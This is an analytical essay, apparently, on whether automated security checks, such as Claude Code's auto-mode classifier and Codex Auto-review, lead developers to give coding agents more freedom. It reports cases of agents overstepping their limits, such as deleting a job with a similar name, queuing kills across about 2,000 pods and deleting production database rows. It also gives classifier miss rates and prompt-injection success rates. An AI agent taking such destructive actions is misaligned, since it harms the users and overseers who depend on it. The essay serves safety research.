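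Nearly all the participants said that missed flaws were worse than false alarms. Some said they would accept a scanner whose warnings were 80% false, as long as it also found real problems. This seems to contradict the idea that developers start ignoring a scanner that raises too many false alarms, but people may be less patient in practice than in an interview. One participant had told a former employer that a scanner with 80% false alarms was "a waste of time", and another had given up on scanners that produced nothing but false alarms. A third warned that developers may dismiss a real flaw because it resembles a false alarm they have seen before.

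Although participants cared so much about missed flaws, most weren't worried about those their own scanners might miss, because they expected human reviewers to find them. Yet they also said they used scanners to make up for reviewers' blind spots. Ami and colleagues call this a paradox. Both views can be reasonable, since two imperfect checks can cover for each other if they miss different things. But this protection weakens if people are less thorough with each check because they rely on the other, or if both checks miss the same flaws. For example, a subtle error in cryptographic code could easily get past both a scanner and a reviewer who isn't a cryptographer.

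Developers also have trouble learning from missed flaws. Most participants said that a scanner's misses had never caused them serious harm, but one pointed out that nobody on their team checked whether the scanner had missed anything. A developer in that position would have the same experience with a good scanner as with a bad one, at least until an attacker found a flaw. Developers who found a miss often had reasons not to report it to the scanner's maker, such as rules against sharing the company's code or earlier reports that had led to nothing.

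These interviews are good evidence of false assurance, but not of risk compensation. Participants generally said they fixed known flaws before a release even if it meant missing a deadline, and one described having to block a release if the security team found a flaw the day before. In such cases, a scanner makes a company more careful. The most expensive mistake in the interviews occurred when managers at one company decided not to run two scanners on what seemed to be a minor fix, and the resulting flaw cost millions.

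Rules that require a clean scan can tempt developers to cheat. One participant described bypassing a scanner's tests under extreme pressure because the security team wouldn't otherwise have approved the work. Such an approval gives other people a false impression of safety.

Ami and colleagues interviewed only 20 people and recruited some of them through their own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common any of these beliefs are. Surveys can cover more people, but they have to screen out false answers. For *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024) received 1,263 responses and discarded 260 from people who claimed to use tools that don't exist. Of the remaining 1,003 people, 204 used static security scanners.

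Developers can find more flaws by using more than one scanner or by changing a scanner's rules. Among the scanner users who answered the relevant questions, 59% used only one scanner, 54% had never changed its rules, and 40% fell into both groups. Inexperience seems to partly explain this. Only 6 of the 32 people who had used scanners for less than a year had configured one, compared with 57 of the 106 people with one to five years of experience.

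Developers who leave a scanner on its standard settings may be busy or may not know that the settings matter, so this isn't necessarily risk compensation. Most users also had some doubts about their scanners, with 53% rating them only moderately effective and 42% rating them very or extremely effective. The survey mainly shows that many developers have a weaker check than they could have. The result could be bad if they then give their software, or an agent, as much freedom as a well-configured scanner would justify, but Bennett and colleagues didn't ask whether they do.

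About 42% of the scanner users in their survey said that company policy required them to use one, so many of them hadn't chosen it out of personal caution. This suggests a way to test whether teams take more risk when they have a scanner, and not just whether they trust it. A company about to introduce a scanner could give it to its teams in random order. Researchers could then compare how much manual review each team did, what it released and how much damage a flaw in that release could cause.

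### Reviewing code with an automated review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how automated comments change the way developers inspect code. In their experiment, 29 developers, 28 of them working professionally at the time, wrote 72 reviews of short programs. Tufano and colleagues had planted problems in the programs, from duplicated code to logical errors. In a third of the reviews, the developers started from scratch. In another third, they started from a review written by GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT Plus at the time. In the rest, they received a review that was presented as automated and listed every planted problem. Tufano and colleagues had written this review themselves and then had ChatGPT rephrase it.

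| Outcome | No automated review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems in the starting review | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Average number of those that developers kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average number of problems in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Typical share of planted problems in the final review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that developers commented on, in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |
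| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They did not find more of the planted problems, which two independent developers had rated as the most serious. GPT-4's reviews had already listed 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers added few that it had missed. In one program, for example, GPT-4 overlooked that numbers were converted to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

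The developers mostly looked at the places the automated review flagged. Each commented on about as many lines as developers working from scratch, but they tended to comment on the same lines as one another. In one program, three developers working without help found eight problems in places that only one of them had mentioned. Three developers given GPT-4's review found only three such problems. This could matter most to teams that rely on several reviewers, because a second reviewer adds little if they look in the same places as the first.

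GPT-4's review contained 42% of the planted problems, and developers found 50% on their own. If their misses had been unrelated, the two together would have found about 71%. They actually found about 50%, so the automated review seems to have added nothing. This may be partly because GPT-4 found the easy problems, which the developers would have noticed anyway. But the developers also contributed fewer problems of their own, about 4.7 per review instead of 7.7. Some of the three-problem difference is presumably due to problems already on GPT-4's list, and the rest suggests that the developers searched less.

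These estimates are uncertain because each condition included only 24 reviews. In the study's statistical model, the estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted problem was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error ranges from about halving the odds to doubling them.

The experiment found that developers with an automated review shifted their attention, but it found no clear evidence that they paid less attention overall. They took somewhat longer on average, although the differences in time weren't statistically significant. Even with the complete review, they had to read each comment and check it against the code. They also weren't significantly more confident in their work. Because the experiment ended when the developers submitted their reviews, it couldn't show whether they would have approved riskier code.

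Factors unrelated to automation can also influence developers. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 people in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. In another experiment, with 85 people, earlier reviewers' comments helped later reviewers find specific types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. Directing attention can therefore be useful, provided the comments point to the most serious problems.

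Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers review the code themselves before reading the automated comments. This wouldn't save any time, but it would let the two reviews cover different parts of the code. A developer could do the same with an agent by deciding which permissions look dangerous before opening the scanner's report.

### More recent evidence on AI reviewers

AI models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with a recent one. The condition in which the automated review listed every planted problem was hypothetical in 2024, but it may now represent the best tools better than the GPT-4 condition does. Developers in that condition kept all the listed problems and still added about as many of their own as developers given GPT-4's review did. They didn't take less time on average either, though this could change once people have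 used an excellent reviewer for months and stopped checking its comments.

In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers at a company that had adopted an AI code reviewer marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved. But *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) notes that in a study with this same result, pull requests (proposed code changes) took longer to close. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research in which about 60% to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved. The usefulness of the comments and the way each team works probably explain much of the difference. Neither figure measures risk compensation, because the share of comments developers resolve doesn't show how carefully they review the rest of the code.

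In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers worried about relying too much on an AI reviewer and about false alarms distracting them from real problems. They also hoped it would find things they couldn't. One said that a person would never find a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, in three minutes. If a tool catches such bugs reliably, the reviewer can reasonably spend those minutes on something else.

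*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers who could trust an AI reviewer to clear up many defects felt freer to concentrate on broader questions, such as the purpose and design of the code. This is the best way for attention to shift, because people still do the work that the tool does badly. Whether it makes the software safer depends on how many low-level defects the AI reviewer misses, which interviews can't measure.

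In the same study, 56% of surveyed developers agreed and 15% disagreed that developers now discuss the design of a code change less before submitting it than they did before AI helped write code. This could increase risk because, although the discussion may still take place during code review, a fundamental problem is harder to fix once the code exists. The survey linked this decline to AI that writes code, not AI that reviews it, so it isn't evidence that automated checks make developers less careful.

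AI models can also rely too heavily on a scanner's results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested models that audit code for vulnerabilities using a static scanner's results. The models accepted the scanner's guarantees, such as a claim that an operation is safe, without checking them against the code. The study therefore warns developers that guarantees need more checking than alarms do. Ami and colleagues found the same problem among people, but it is harder to notice in AI models. A team that adds an AI auditor after its scanner may think it has two independent checks, when the auditor could simply accept a false guarantee from the scanner. One possible remedy is to have the auditor examine the code before it receives the scanner's report, as Tufano and colleagues recommend for human reviewers.

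## Whether checks lead developers to give agents more freedom

Some developers give agents more freedom because of an automated check, and several say so. Nobody appears to have measured how much more, or how much of the safety gain the extra freedom cancels. The best evidence comes from auto mode in Claude Code, because Anthropic has published figures on how well the check works and how people use the agent. These figures suggest that most developers would have to increase an agent's exposure several times to cancel the benefit, but that developers who used to review every action carefully can lose safety without granting the agent anything new.

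### How auto mode replaces the person who approves actions

Claude Code originally requested the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of these requests. Developers tired of clicking could set up a sandbox, which takes work to configure, or start the agent with a flag that turned off every prompt. Anthropic built auto mode as an option between these two, in which a classifier decides whether to approve actions in place of the user.

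Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project folder because a developer can undo those edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which is a language model. The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If that decision is to block, a slower second pass reasons about the same action and can reverse the decision.

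The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's exact commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain hidden instructions. A separate program scans those pages and files and adds a warning if something looks like an attack. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to ask the user.

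Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions, in which the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. In one incident the company logged, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

| Test set | First pass alone | Both passes |
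|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The test also leaves out harm that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

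The second pass multiplied the miss rate by about 2.6 and divided the false-alarm rate by about 21. Anthropic gave up some of the available safety to reduce interruptions before any developer had made a decision. It may have had little choice, since a check that blocked one harmless action in twelve could lead developers to go back to using no check.

### What people catch and what the classifier catches

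A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. By August 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate for individual requests at 97%, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented. They evidently still thought about some decisions. To find out whether they also read the individual requests, someone has to plant requests that a careful reader would refuse.

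Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers as they worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same.

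The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If they had reviewed every command alongside the classifier, the number of misses would have fallen only from 116 to 110. People who review like this would therefore lose almost no protection by leaving the job to the classifier.

Real developers may do better than the testers, who had no code or data of their own at risk. A developer may read more carefully when the agent can reach a real customer database. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this could have made them more careful than usual. The classifier might also have missed subtler commands more often.

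The testers couldn't change the agent's permissions or choose its tasks, so their results show how good the check is but not whether anyone takes more risk because of it.

### How much extra exposure would cancel the gain

When a check replaces a reviewer, harm returns to its old level once exposure has grown by a factor equal to the reviewer's miss rate divided by the check's. The testers missed 910 commands and the classifier missed 116, so this factor is about 7.8. It falls to 5.1 if the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, as in the March test. If real developers catch half of the dangerous commands and the classifier misses 11%, it is 4.5. These figures assume that every missed command does equal damage and that the classifier works as well on new tasks as on old ones.

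The little evidence available suggests that actual growth is well below these levels. Anthropic reports that developers on Team and Enterprise plans who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. If exposure also grew by 25%, harm would be about 16% of its old level instead of 13%, which would offset roughly 4% of the reduction. To cancel the whole reduction, the average stakes of each pull request would also have to rise more than sixfold.

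But pull requests are a poor measure of exposure. They don't show whether the developer also gave the agent a production password, and an agent doing research overnight may open only a few. Developers who chose auto mode may also have already been more productive.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic's customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. That figure is higher than 7.8, but it isn't a ninefold increase in exposure. It shows that people step in less often, not that the agent does more dangerous work. For example, an agent that used to stop for approval every five minutes during a 45-minute task might now run straight through. Its longest stretch of uninterrupted work would be nine times as long, but it would perform the same actions with the same permissions.

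### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

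Unlike the paid testers, these users were free to respond to the check by giving the agent riskier work, so the comparison should include some of the effect of any risk compensation within a session. It would miss the effect of running more sessions, because the percentages describe harm per flagged session, not per developer.

The comparison also depends on how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode, and Anthropic did not publish those rates. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode. If the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 263 auto mode sessions, about six of the flagged sessions in each mode would contain serious harm, and the two modes would be equally dangerous.

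Users also chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for their most dangerous work. Vorwerck describes how Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks every action by hand when the agent can change production systems. Such sessions have far more potential for serious harm than work on a private hobby project, so choices like his make manual approval look worse than it is. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, which may exclude many companies with sensitive systems.

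Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers trust it with more work, so the company has a reason to publish favourable comparisons. But it also paid for some outside testing and published results that count against auto mode, including the 17% miss rate. The direction of its findings is therefore more believable than their exact size.

### Three starting points

Whether auto mode makes a developer safer depends heavily on what it replaces. The table is based on the assumption that the classifier misses 11% to 17% of dangerous actions. The 95% catch rate for careful reviewers is also an assumption, because no study has measured it.

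| What the developer did before | Dangerous actions stopped before | Harm after switching, with the same exposure | Exposure at which harm is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped all checks | 0% | 11% to 17% of the old level | 5.9 to 9.1 times the old level |
| Clicked through prompts | 13.6% | 13% to 20% of the old level | 5.1 to 7.8 times the old level |
| Reviewed carefully | 95% | 2.2 to 3.4 times the old level | 29% to 45% of the old level |

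#### Developers who skipped all checks

According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off. Developers who work this way have few permissions left to grant, so their exposure to risk can grow mainly through longer runs, more sessions or riskier tasks. Auto mode will probably make these developers safer.

The gain can still be small for a particular danger. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, trying each ten times. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but without it, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. A developer who connected an agent to untrusted websites because of the auto mode result would be crediting the classifier with protection that came almost entirely from the model.

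OpenAI's Auto-review, the equivalent feature in Codex, made a larger difference in the same test. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. A developer who moved from full access to Auto-review could therefore expose the agent to about 3.3 times as many such attacks before as many succeeded as under full access. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, so these figures may be out of date.

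#### Developers who clicked through

Many developers who used manual approval had already weakened it. About half of the active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allowed any Python code, which amounts to allowing almost any command. Across all users, 62% had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

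Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, since they would let dangerous commands bypass the classifier, and restores them if the developer leaves auto mode. Developers who relied on these rules take some freedom away from the agent when they switch to auto mode.

#### Developers who reviewed carefully

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In the table's example, the agent has the same tools and tasks, and harm more than doubles only because a fairly good reviewer replaces a very good one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

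This became a practical problem in August 2026, when the default changed from manual approval to auto mode. Before then, careful reviewers had no need to select manual approval because it was already on. Users who had explicitly chosen a mode kept it or were asked whether to switch. Those who had left the original setting in place received a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode. Some careful reviewers may therefore have lost manual approval without deciding to give it up.

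An overall average can hide this loss. Suppose developers who skip all checks account for 25% of agents' work, those who click through them account for 70%, and careful reviewers account for 5% but have 20 times the stakes. If everyone switches to a classifier that misses 11%, total harm falls by about 76%. But harm from the careful reviewers' agents more than doubles, and its share of the total rises from about 6% to about half.

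### Developers who say a check let them do more

The clearest individual example comes from Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. Its engineers hated approving prompts, but the company considered turning the prompts off too dangerous. According to Vorwerck, engineer Kai Zhou now runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode and starts research agents that work overnight. One ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Zhou said that "only auto mode enables this kind of workload".

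This is risk compensation, because Nuro would not have allowed the same unsupervised run without the check. The decision may still be safe, since the overnight agents work towards measurable goals, engineers have banned the most dangerous commands, and Zhou returns to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. Anthropic selected the customers in this article to promote auto mode, so their experience doesn't show how common such changes are.

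Anthropic has made a similar change. Its *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, whereas such access is now routine. Anthropic credits safeguards and model training with making failures less likely, but accepts that the possible damage grows as agents get more access. It also says that not using capable agents now means giving up more than before. Because Anthropic had several reasons for the decision, nobody can tell how much of the extra access is due to checks.

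During a long session at Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent from killing processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier prevented the damage, but an agent without access to those systems could not have attempted it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing as a way to make Claude Code safer while letting it work more independently. Anthropic says sandboxing later cut permission prompts by 84%, and that a tight boundary lets developers "relax oversight". The drop in prompts doesn't necessarily increase risk, because many of the missing prompts were for actions that the sandbox had made much less dangerous. Developers would lose some of the safety benefit if they also stopped reading the remaining prompts.

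OpenAI reports the same pattern for Codex. In Auto-review mode, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and the automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests that reach it. OpenAI says the feature "increases our confidence in running long agentic tasks without synchronous human oversight". Within the company, Auto-review sessions account for most of the text that the Codex desktop app processes. These statements suggest that checks lead to longer unsupervised runs, but OpenAI doesn't say how long the runs would be without Auto-review.

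*Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in the company's tests. That catch rate alone would let a developer who previously had no review increase exposure about tenfold without more overeager actions getting through. The rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%, because the two companies tested different actions.

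### What developers say about granting permission

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 software practitioners how they handle agents' requests and surveyed 107 others about permissions.

| Circumstance | Share more likely to grant permission |
|---|---|
| The agent asks only to read | 98.1% |
| The agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| The access has clear limits | 81.3% |
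| The developer trusts the tool or its maker | 57.0% |
| Safeguards constrain risky actions | 55.1% |

Developers apparently respond more to hard limits on what an agent can reach than to safeguards in general. This makes sense, since a developer can more easily see which folder an agent may change than how often a classifier fails. But the survey didn't distinguish runtime classifiers from other safeguards, and people may not behave as they say they would.

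Three of the people interviewed said they paid less attention to an agent's requests when it worked in a controlled environment. One survey respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools so they wouldn't have to pay attention all the time. Paying less attention offsets little of the boundary's benefit if the boundary holds and nothing valuable is inside it. In another case, a developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed other projects too.

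Of the respondents, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never let it run commands with full administrator rights. If they mean it, even an excellent check won't persuade them to grant these permissions. But 20.6% approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline described accepting whatever the agent wrote and shipping it once it passed a test. Time pressure and habit can evidently weaken supervision even when developers haven't adopted an automated safety check.

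Salerno and colleagues recruited people through personal contacts and social media, and participants reported their own behaviour. The survey is useful for learning what developers consider when they grant permission, but it can't show what a particular check caused them to do.

### Freedom grows with experience too

People were already giving Claude Code more freedom before auto mode existed. In its February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. If researchers only compared developers before and after they got auto mode, they could mistake this trend for an effect of the classifier.

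Experience may not explain the whole difference either. People who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions. Sandboxing also became available in October 2025, during the study period, and may have encouraged some users to turn off approvals.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it means automatic approval shouldn't count as a complete loss of oversight. But longer turns give users more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns were nearly twice as long, they would be interrupting no more often per minute than new users.

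Interrupting also works only if the user notices the problem in time. Anthropic later acknowledged that noticing problems gets harder as agents write more complicated commands, and even harder when a person supervises several agents at once. Zhou's three or four parallel sessions are an example.

Better performance can also lead developers to give agents more freedom. Among Anthropic employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Employees may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help. But across all users, the longest runs grew steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks or product improvements also played a part.

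### An experiment with three ways to grant permission

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of travel and office tasks. None of them worked in software, so they may differ from developers. The agent attempted 11 necessary actions and 7 that went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

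Some participants approved or denied every action themselves. Others had an automated reviewer, which allowed 8 harmless actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overstepped. The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Outcome | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
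|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overstepping actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The comparison between the first two groups comes close to a test of automation complacency. Both groups saw prompts for the same seven overstepping actions. These made up 70% of all prompts with the automated reviewer and 39% without it, so participants who understood that the reviewer filtered prompts had good reason to be more suspicious of the ones they saw. They still approved slightly more of the overstepping actions than participants without the reviewer did. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the reviewer made people more careful.

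Writing rules had the worst result. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and then they usually approved. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected, or perhaps a prompt looked more legitimate because it followed their own rule. Yan's data can't separate these explanations, and the approval rate leaves out participants who chose "never". Late in the study, Yan assigned all new participants to the group that wrote rules, so the groups weren't entirely random.

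All three groups felt about equally in control, although those who wrote rules blocked much less. This resembles false assurance. But all participants supervised the same tasks and couldn't add new ones, so the result isn't evidence that a check leads people to give an agent more freedom.

### Developers who took freedom away

Experience with agents can also make developers stricter. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and watched 14 of them write code with an AI agent. One developer had removed an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he didn't want. Another was alarmed to discover during the session that the agent could run scripts on his computer, and said he would stop it immediately if it ran one he hadn't requested.

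These developers restricted their agents because they had seen what the agents did or could do. Checks could encourage the same response by reporting what they block. If auto mode reports that it stopped a deletion, the developer may remove the agent's permission to delete. But if the agent finds another route without telling the developer, the developer may never learn that the permission was dangerous.

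In auto mode, an agent can often recover from a block without involving anyone. This is convenient, but developers may miss useful warnings. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of one Gusto team's sessions since mid-May 2026 contained a block. A study could follow these developers to see whether they later tightened the agent's permissions, left them unchanged or loosened them because they had seen the classifier work. Martin Emde of Gusto suggested the last of these when he said that seeing auto mode block "at the right time" gives his team the confidence to move quickly.

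Developers who are concerned about security don't always act cautiously. None of the 14 developers whom Bappy and colleagues observed mentioned security in their first instructions to the agent, even though many had just discussed it in the interview. Only two caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. Studies therefore need to record developers' settings and tasks, not just ask them how careful they are.

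### Which checks should change behaviour most

Auto mode often meets all four of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation: developers notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behavior, and they are able to change it. The program that scans web pages for hidden instructions is much less noticeable, because it only adds a warning to the text that the agent reads. It should therefore lead to less risk compensation than auto mode's classifier, even if it prevents as much harm.

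Employers can also limit how much freedom developers give agents. Nuro's engineers block recursive deletion in their settings, so the agent can't delete whole folders even in auto mode. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, platform engineering manager Evan Magnussen set auto mode to refuse actions that send messages to other people. However, the company made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and its settings don't limit how long they leave agents running. Magnussen says employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours.

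The motive should also be strongest where an agent can use extra time productively. Nuro's research agents can keep testing ideas all night, so removing prompts makes a large difference. But Kunsman mostly works in bursts of about 20 minutes and told Vorwerck that he wasn't looking for longer runs. So how much a check lengthens unsupervised sessions, if at all, could vary greatly between developers.

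### A trial that could measure the effect

A randomised rollout of the checks could show how much developers compensate. Researchers would first record each developer's usual permissions, run lengths and tasks for several weeks. With the developers' general consent, they would also plant a few harmless test prompts that look dangerous, to see who reviews carefully and who clicks through. They could then analyse developers from each of the three starting points separately, because an average across all developers might hide a loss among careful reviewers.

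Auto mode makes two changes at once, adding a classifier and removing prompts. A developer might leave an agent running overnight because the classifier seems safe, or simply because the agent no longer stops at 10:15 p.m. to ask a question. To separate these reasons, researchers could randomly divide developers who use manual approval into three groups:

- **Manual approval:** The developer approves actions as before.
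- **Manual approval with a classifier:** The developer still approves actions, but knows that a classifier will block dangerous ones they let through.
- **Auto mode:** The classifier replaces the developer's approval.

Developers who have both manual approval and a classifier face the same prompts as those who have manual approval alone. If the developers with the classifier grant more permissions, the likely cause is that they trust it. Any further increase in auto mode shows the effect of removing the prompts.

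Developers who skip all checks have no prompts to remove, so researchers would need a different comparison for them. They could add the classifier for all of these developers but announce it prominently to only half. Both halves would have the same protection, so any difference in how much freedom they give their agents would come from knowing about the classifier. That difference would probably shrink as the other half noticed blocked actions, so the first few weeks would be the most informative.

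Researchers should randomise whole teams, since colleagues often share settings and copy one another's habits. They should also analyse developers in their originally assigned groups, even those who switch modes. Otherwise, developers who return to manual approval for dangerous work would distort the results, as they may have done in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions.

The trial should measure total serious harm per developer, because harm per action or per session can hide risk compensation. Reviewers who grade the harm shouldn't know which group a session came from, and they should examine a random sample of sessions as well as flagged ones. The trial should last for months, because habits like Nuro's overnight runs take time to develop.

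Serious harm is rare, so the trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a check halves serious incidents, researchers would need roughly 50 incidents in the group without the check and 25 in the group with it. If one developer in 200 had a serious incident without the check, each group would need about 10,000 developers. Measuring changes in permissions and run length would take far fewer developers, because every developer provides data on both.

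Few organisations other than the companies that make coding agents could run a trial this large. As of October 2026, Anthropic had not yet made auto mode the default for its Enterprise customers. It could choose at random which of them to switch first, which would create a comparison group with little extra effort. Outside researchers could then analyse the results under a plan published in advance.

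## When a check justifies giving an agent more freedom

A trial could show that a check leads developers to give agents more freedom, but it could not show whether they are wrong to do so. Some developers adopt a check because they want to give agents more freedom, and their choice is justified if that freedom is worth the added risk.

### The case for autonomy and the case for least privilege

An agent that can do nothing dangerous usually can't do much that is useful either. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security guideline for developers, gives the example of Email-Bot, an assistant that has to read messages from strangers, search the user's private mail and send replies. An attacker could exploit each of these abilities. If a check makes them safe enough to allow, the user gains an assistant they couldn't otherwise have had. Keeping the agent as restricted as before would waste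 much of the check's value, and developers may not bother to install a scanner if they get nothing in return. Even in Trammell's model, where safety work can lower the chance of survival, the lab benefits from the capability it adds.

The rival view is that developers should set permissions by least privilege, whatever a scan finds. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. An agent that summarises e-mail doesn't need payment rights, even after a clean scan. Least privilege also limits the damage from accidents that nobody has thought of, whereas a scanner mostly finds problems that somebody anticipated. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that security is a negative requirement, because anyone proving a system secure would have to show that they had overlooked no possible threat.

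They also recommend denying access by default and listing what is allowed, instead of allowing access unless there is a reason to refuse. If someone forgets to list a permission, people soon notice because the program fails to do something it should. A forgotten prohibition can let the program do something it shouldn't, and this may go unnoticed for a long time. A classifier that searches for dangerous actions has the same weakness, because nothing visible happens when it misses one.

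The two views conflict less than they seem to, because least privilege doesn't determine which tasks an agent should have. A good check can be a reason to let an agent pay invoices, and least privilege is then a reason to let it pay only known suppliers. Least privilege clearly rules out granting a permission that no task requires just because a scan came back clean. Saltzer and Schroeder treat their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and want someone to carefully review any design that violates one.

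Meta's Rule of Two puts a limit on combinations of permissions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input from untrusted sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker who wants to steal mail through Email-Bot needs the agent to have all three properties. The developer can stop the attack by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, by keeping it away from private data, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients. If a task requires all three properties, Meta wants a person or "another reliable means of validation" to supervise the agent.

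Meta intends its rule to apply only until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. So Meta accepts that a good enough check would justify more freedom, but it didn't think one existed in October 2025. Meta also says the rule should supplement least privilege, not replace it. An agent can satisfy the rule and still have too many permissions or make serious mistakes, and a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning.

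### An invented example: the e-mail agent that pays bills

Suppose an e-mail agent has a 2% chance per month of being hijacked, and a hijacking costs $1,000. The expected loss is $20 a month. A scanner then cuts the chance to 0.4%. Reassured, the developer lets the agent pay bills from the company's account, which raises the loss from a hijacking to $50,000. The expected loss is now $200 a month, ten times what it was before the scanner.

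| Arrangement | Monthly chance of hijacking | Possible loss | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner, no payments | 2% | $1,000 | $20 |
| Scanner, no payments | 0.4% | $1,000 | $4 |
| Scanner, payments without a cap | 0.4% | $50,000 | $200 |
| Scanner, payments capped at $4,000 a month | 0.4% | $5,000 | $20 |
| No scanner, payments without a cap | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 |

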